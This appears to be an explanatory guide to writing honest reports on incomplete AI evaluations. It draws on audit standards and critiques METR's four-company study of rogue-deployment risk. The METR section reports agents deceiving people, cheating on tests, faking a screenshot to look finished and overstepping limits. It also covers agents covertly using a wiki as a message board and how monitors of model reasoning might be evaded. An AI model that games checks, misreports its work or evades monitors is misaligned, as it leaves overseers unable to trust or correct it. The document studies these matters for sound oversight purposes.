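None of these guidelines deals with a developer that refuses access. The omission is understandable in STREAM, since a developer reporting on its own model already has access, but it is more serious in guidance for outsiders. ISED treats withholding information as the evaluator's decision, although the developer may have a contractual right to decide. The AEF-1 standard partly fills the gap by covering limits on access and publication. An evaluator can use STREAM's criteria for the tests, follow AEF-1 on the working terms, and attach the request log.

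Knowing how much was redacted can help readers even if the content has to stay secret. In a sample question in STREAM, part of the answer is replaced by a note that the missing text contained four steps and about 600 words. Evaluators can label a developer's redactions the same way, and can also state whether their conclusions depend on the missing material, as METR did in its work at Anthropic.

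### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Auditors of company accounts have long had rules for this problem. The international standard ISA 705 covers scope limitations, in which an auditor can't get the evidence they need. Suppose a company won't let its auditor count the stock in a warehouse. The auditor must ask the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for other evidence, such as delivery records. If that evidence is good enough, the auditor can give a normal opinion.

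If it isn't, the auditor considers how much harm an undetected error could do:

- If the possible effect is material, meaning large enough to affect readers' decisions, but contained, the auditor gives a **qualified opinion**. It says that the accounts are sound "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence.
- If the possible effect is also pervasive, because it could run through the accounts or distort a large part of them, an exception isn't enough. The auditor withdraws if the law allows, or issues a **disclaimer of opinion**, which says that the auditor can't give an opinion at all.

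Neither means that the accounts are wrong. An auditor who has evidence of errors that are both material and pervasive gives an adverse opinion instead.

The evaluator of the invented assistant likewise looked for other evidence when it asked to test the business agents on invented files.

The buyer's 5% limit also provides a test of what is material. If the tested part has a 2% error rate and every untested task goes wrong, then

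highest overall rate = 2% + 98% × untested share

This reaches 5% when the untested share is about 3%. A smaller gap can't change the buyer's decision, apart from sampling error.

| Untested share of tasks | Possible overall error rate | Closest auditor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% to 4.0% | Unmodified: the gap can't break the limit |
| 5% | 1.9% to 6.9% | Qualified: the gap could break the limit, but only if more than about 62% of the untested tasks went wrong |
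| 30% | 1.4% to 31.4% | Disclaimer: the gap could overwhelm everything the evaluator measured |

Evaluators have to judge when a qualified opinion is no longer enough. If 30% of tasks are untested, reporting "a 2% error rate, except for business agents and internal use" would be a poor compromise, since most readers would remember only the 2%.

### Where the comparison breaks down

When auditors can't check some accounts, they often still know roughly how much money is in them because they know the total. Similarly, the share of tasks left untested indicates how much those tasks could change an error rate, but not how much they matter when evaluators are looking for a dangerous ability or a rare act of sabotage. An untested 1% of tasks could justify a disclaimer on the claim that the assistant never tampers with its monitors, if those tasks gave it the best opportunity to do so.

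ISA 705 also bars an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the whole accounts from giving a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers might think the two contradict each other. AI evaluators shouldn't copy this rule. A customer who uses only the chat app has good reason to want the chat result, and withholding it would waste the best evidence available. But the auditors' worry is sensible, so before giving any partial figures, the evaluator should say that it has no overall figure.

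A disclaimer also usually matters less to an AI developer than to a company undergoing a financial audit. Lenders, investors and regulators often insist on a clean audit, so a company that blocks its auditor can face serious consequences. An AI developer can usually still release its product after a disclaimer. Until buyers or regulators start to ask for clean opinions, the wording alone will put little pressure on developers to give evaluators more access.

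*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites ISA 705 in arguing that auditors should "make adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The standard is more cautious than that phrase suggests. A refusal may make an auditor more alert to fraud, but in the resulting opinion the auditor reports that evidence is missing, without saying what it would have shown. The same restraint suits AI evaluators. They can explain how far the developer's refusal should shift a reader's estimate, as long as they label this as judgment and keep it separate from the measured results.

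### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose that every audit report should say how much confidence readers can place in it. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; anything the company hides |
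| 2: moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, and interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in systems they didn't sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
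| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The level describes the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, whether favourable or not, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them.

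The evaluation of the invented assistant would not reach even level 1, because the evaluator had only ordinary test accounts for part of one version. This is worth stating because a reader who sees "independent evaluation" may imagine something closer to level 3.

The paper also describes "portfolio blindness", the mistake of judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one goes unexamined. An incomplete report can easily encourage this mistake, even when its finding about the visible system is accurate. To prevent this, the report has to list the exclusions and the reason for each, including denied access. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. For the assistant, those conditions would include the model version, its tools and its safeguards.

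A level mixes how much the auditors could see with how much they found out. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluation results useful now that key AI companies have promised evaluators access to their operations. Its title is also a good rule for writing reports. "We had full access to the monitoring system for three months" only describes an opportunity, whereas "We drew 200 alerts at random, and staff had investigated 130 of them within a day" gives readers something to judge the company by. An evaluator might get that second result after a week on site, or spend a year there without getting it. Access matters to readers mainly because it shows what the evaluator could have found, so a report should list each kind of access alongside what the evaluator did with it.

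### What the law requires

Much of the reporting on AI risk is becoming compulsory, but mostly for developers. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the state laws' main duties:

| Rule | What developers must report | Outside scrutiny | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | A report to the EU's AI Office on each model, its most serious risks and how the company manages them | "Appropriate" access for outside evaluators | August 2025, when the underlying duties in the AI Act began |
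| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Developers must say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory annual audit | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duties similar to those in California and New York | An annual independent audit, from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

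These laws put their main duties on the largest developers. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Some of the rules apply directly to gaps in an evaluation. The EU code requires evaluations to show external validity, which the International Network explains as whether test results carry over to real conditions. A developer that tested only its chat app would struggle to show this for its business agents. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The EU code and two other sets of rules also require risk reports on developers' internal use of AI, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to writing them. Such a report would at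 least give the assistant's evaluator the developer's own account of the 10% of tasks the evaluator couldn't test.

A developer can fulfil these reporting duties without disclosing which of an outside evaluator's requests it refused. Illinois's audits could change that from 2028 if the auditors state what they couldn't examine.

### A model conclusion

Here is how an overstated conclusion about the invented assistant might read:

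> Independent testing shows that the assistant is highly reliable. It made serious errors in just 2% of tasks, well within the 5% limit that buyers expect. The evaluator had extensive access, ran 1,400 tests and found no evidence of problems with the business agents.

The numbers are right, but "the assistant" has four parts and the evaluator tested only two. The 2% figure applies to only 70% of tasks, while the 5% limit applies to all of them. The phrase "extensive access" doesn't describe what the evaluator learned. There was no evidence of problems with the business agents because nobody outside the company had tested them.

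A correct version is longer:

> **This evaluation does not establish how often the assistant as a whole makes serious errors**, because the developer did not allow tests of the business agents or of its own internal use, which together account for 30% of tasks. In the other 70%, version 3 made serious errors in 28 of 1,400 test tasks in June, or 2.0% (95% interval: 1.3% to 2.9%). The rate was 1.0% in the chat app and 4.5% in the API, using accounts with the usual safeguards on. The developer supplied the shares of tasks but refused the usage records needed to check them. With no assumption about the untested part, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%, or from 0.9% to 32.0% after allowing for sampling error. It would exceed the buyer's 5% limit if more than 12% of untested tasks ended in serious errors, or more than about 10% if the true rate in the tested part is 2.9%.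 The developer refused test accounts for the business agents, citing customer contracts, and then refused a test on invented files, citing a lack of staff. It has its own results for the agents but calls them preliminary and has not shared them. It refused access to internal use, citing unreleased research, and did not say whether it has results. The evaluator therefore does not assume that the untested parts resemble the tested ones. These results do not support a claim that the assistant meets the 5% limit, or that the business agents are as reliable as the API. They apply only to version 3 with the tools and safeguards it had in June. The developer requested no redactions, and the full request log is attached.

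In the paragraph on the 1,400 tests, the evaluator should state whether it compared its test accounts with ordinary ones and, if so, give the result.

Few people will quote five paragraphs, so the evaluator should also write a one-sentence summary for them to quote: "The assistant made serious errors in 2% of chat and API tasks, but the developer did not allow tests of its business agents or internal use, so the overall rate is unknown." Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes its own summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. An evaluator can ask in the access agreement for the right to do this, and for the right to publish a correction if the developer quotes the 2% figure without the rest of the sentence.

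## Judge a published partial evaluation: METR's study of four AI companies

Real evaluators can seldom identify exactly what they missed, as the evaluator of the invented assistant could with its missing 30% of tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR published the report on 19 May with an unusually frank account of its compromises, so an outsider can work out in which direction each one might have biased the result.

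### How METR ran the study

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR had more freedom here than in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, which OpenAI had to approve.

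METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, summarises the study's findings. Where progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete it or make it look complete. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app to prove it had done the job, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

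METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they couldn't make them highly robust. It judged that agents couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

### What the two conclusions claim

METR judged that a rogue deployment was plausible but didn't report seeing one, though its warning looks like an existence claim. Its summary gave no probability, so one reader might take "plausibly" to mean a 10% chance and another 60%, and both could agree with METR.

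The reassurance is much easier to refute than the warning because it claims that something is absent, and that has to be true at all four companies. The warning would be worth acting on even if it were true at only one.

METR originally wanted to make a broader claim. In its *Progress Report* (2025), from the previous November, it planned to regularly assess whether "the frontier AI industry in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI, by assessing each company and combining the results. The study ended up covering four American companies and included neither xAI nor any Chinese developer.

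The warning applies fairly easily to other companies, since a developer with equally capable agents and no better safeguards would plausibly face the same risk. The reassurance is harder to generalize because another company might have more capable agents or be worse at investigating them.

### What METR tested and what it took on trust

METR combined its own tests with company information and public sources:

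| Part of the argument | METR's own evidence | What depends on the companies' word | What could change if that information were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Results on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges | How staff used agents; whether METR received the most capable models | The reassurance, if a company had a stronger model |
| Motive | Cheating in METR's own tests | Incidents that companies reported privately; the incentives in training | The finding that METR knew of no serious attempts to gain long-term power |
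| Opportunity | Experiments on misleading reasoning; three weeks of testing monitors at Anthropic | Model architecture; how companies trained the models' reasoning; most details of monitoring | The reassurance, if monitors missed more than METR thought |

The warning depends least on trust because METR saw agents cheat in its own tests. Secure AI Now reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. The newsletter also reports 44 incidents of agents overreaching or deceiving people. That total is less informative than the percentage because METR collected the incidents from public reports, private disclosures and its own tests, and nobody knows how many tasks they came from.

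Some of the information the companies supplied was also too vague to measure coverage with. Secure AI Now quotes Anthropic as saying that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code, and Google as saying that staff used AI help in "almost all" work that involved writing code. These statements show that use was widespread, but not what share of it the companies monitored.

METR thought monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because of what the companies told it. Information about the models' architecture implied that they couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR could partly check this by testing the models with their written reasoning turned off. It was less able to check the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Checking those statements would require training records, which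 is why Apollo Research wants evaluators to inspect such records.

METR tested monitors from the inside only at Anthropic, in an exercise that an Anthropic employee had arranged separately from the four-company study. METR judged that current models would find it very hard to exploit the weaknesses its researcher discovered. For the other three companies, METR relied mainly on what they told it about their monitoring. METR's own limits may explain some of this gap. Haggstrom (2026), in *The situation we are in*, quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the work that companies and governments ask them to do.

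METR also treated the absence of reports as evidence. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. How reassuring that is depends on how likely METR was to hear of such a case. If a company had a 60% chance of noticing one and an 80% chance of then telling METR, METR would hear of it 48% of the time, so hearing nothing would only about halve the odds that it had happened. If the chances were 90% and 95%, hearing nothing would divide the odds by about seven.

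*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did. The only date Moody gives, 26 May, falls after METR's study, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI hid anything from METR in February or March. But it suggests that outsiders can wait a long time to hear about an incident.

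### Companies could leave silently

Any company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. A company would have had the most reason to withdraw after reading an unfavourable private report, so the companies that remained could look safer than the full group that started.

All four companies named in the report stayed to the end, but another company could have started and avoided the published assessment by leaving. METR doesn't say in its summary how many companies it invited. On its website, it lists Amazon and these four among the companies with which it has piloted "frontier risk assessments", without specifying which pilot each one joined. Amazon may have taken part in a different exercise, so it would be unfair to infer that it left this one, although the published information doesn't rule that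 out.

Neither conclusion about the four companies depends on which other companies might have left the study. A reassuring conclusion about the whole industry would depend on that, because one missing company could be the exception.

The option of silent exit may have affected the study even if no company used it, because an evaluator that knows a company can withdraw has a reason to avoid arguments over details. METR says that its need for good relationships with companies influenced both the decision to offer silent exit and smaller judgments during the study.

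Publishing the number of withdrawals would help, but there are so few leading developers that readers would try to guess which company had withdrawn. METR could avoid this by naming the participants before anyone has seen results. Some companies might then refuse to join, but readers would know which ones had started.

### METR decided which redactions to mention

METR states at the top of its summary that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A footnote explains that METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgment. Companies also removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't flag those.

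METR had seen this material before it reached its conclusions, so removing it from the report didn't change them, but it did weaken the published case for them. Companies had more reason to remove details that supported the warning, so the report is probably somewhat milder than the evidence METR saw.

Small omissions can also add up. Suppose a company removes five independent details that would each raise the odds of a serious problem by 30%. None may look highly relevant alone, but together they would multiply the odds by 3.7 (1.3⁵). METR could take all five into account, but readers would have to trust that it had.

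The redaction statement covers only what METR saw, which is a more serious problem for the reassurance. If a company never told METR about an incident or a stronger model, the company had nothing about it to redact.

### METR left out some unflattering claims

METR says that in some cases it didn't make an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. If METR applied that test correctly, neither conclusion depends on the claims it left out.

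The omissions still favour the companies, unless METR was equally strict about flattering claims. Each decision can be right and the overall result still too favourable, as when an evaluator rechecks only the answers it marked as errors. Readers should therefore check carefully any praise that has little evidence behind it.

A claim can also be irrelevant to METR's question but useful to someone else. A bank choosing between two companies' agents might care about a weakness that had no bearing on rogue deployments. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. When it reports that monitors varied in quality, readers of the summary can't tell whose were worst, so the weakest company avoids embarrassment and the strongest gets no credit.

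### METR's defence and its critics

METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises, though it acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". It argues that the companies allowed more direct access and editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, and that the pilot was a step towards a method others can repeat. Its defence of the warning is convincing, because METR found enough problems to issue it even though silent exits, redactions and omitted criticism would all tend to hide them.

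METR told supporters in its 2026 progress report that the study could bound the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". That reassurance needs more caution than METR gave it. METR may well have had fewer doubts than before, but its readers have to rely on company statements they can't see and on METR's judgment of which redactions mattered.

METR could be biased in either direction. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from them, in the form of tokens. Barnes, who leads METR, has said publicly that developers are likely on track to build AI capable of causing human extinction, possibly within a few years. Her concern makes METR's reassurance a little more credible.

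A commenter on the Substack version of METR's summary argued that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation. Secure AI Now makes a similar criticism but blames the voluntary arrangement rather than METR. It objects to the silent exits, the companies' redaction rights and the small number of participants, and wants Congress to make such assessments mandatory. A law could specify who takes part and what they must disclose, but someone would still have to decide which redactions were justified.

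The newsletter also shows how easily a careful conclusion loses its qualifications. Near the top, it reports that agents had plausible means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission, but it omits the word "small" there and gives the reassurance only much later. A reader who stopped early would learn only half of METR's finding.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, sets a more demanding standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions, relying as little as possible on the evaluators' judgment. Publishing the evidence would also help outsiders spot evaluators who are too friendly to companies. By that standard, the unmarked redactions are a weakness even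 if METR judged every one of them correctly.

Cotra also doubts that verifying companies' safety claims should be the priority, because most of those claims are still too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators choose their own questions and produce new evidence. The four-company study partly did this, since METR itself chose the question about rogue deployments.

METR recommends clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It also wants periodic outside assessments of internal AI use throughout the industry.

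### Whether the findings still hold

The report was nine weeks out of date when METR published it. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so it did not present its reassurance as lasting.

Later measurements support that caution. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the mostly software-related tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would have grown by about half between the end of METR's study and its publication, and more than fivefold by early December. METR's reassurance depended on limits to what agents could do, and those limits were moving quickly, although completing longer software tasks isn't the same as hiding from investigators.

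METR tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026. As of 5 December, neither its home page nor its list of publications, *Updates*, showed a second four-company report. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since neither page lists the May report either. Money should be less of an obstacle than in the spring, because METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

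METR has meanwhile published several studies of single companies, including its later work inside Anthropic and a three-week test of OpenAI's monitors with Redwood Research. These can't be read as an update of the May report, because the terms and evidence differ. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. The newer studies on METR's list concern Anthropic and OpenAI, so a regulator can't use them to check whether the reassurance still holds at Google or Meta.
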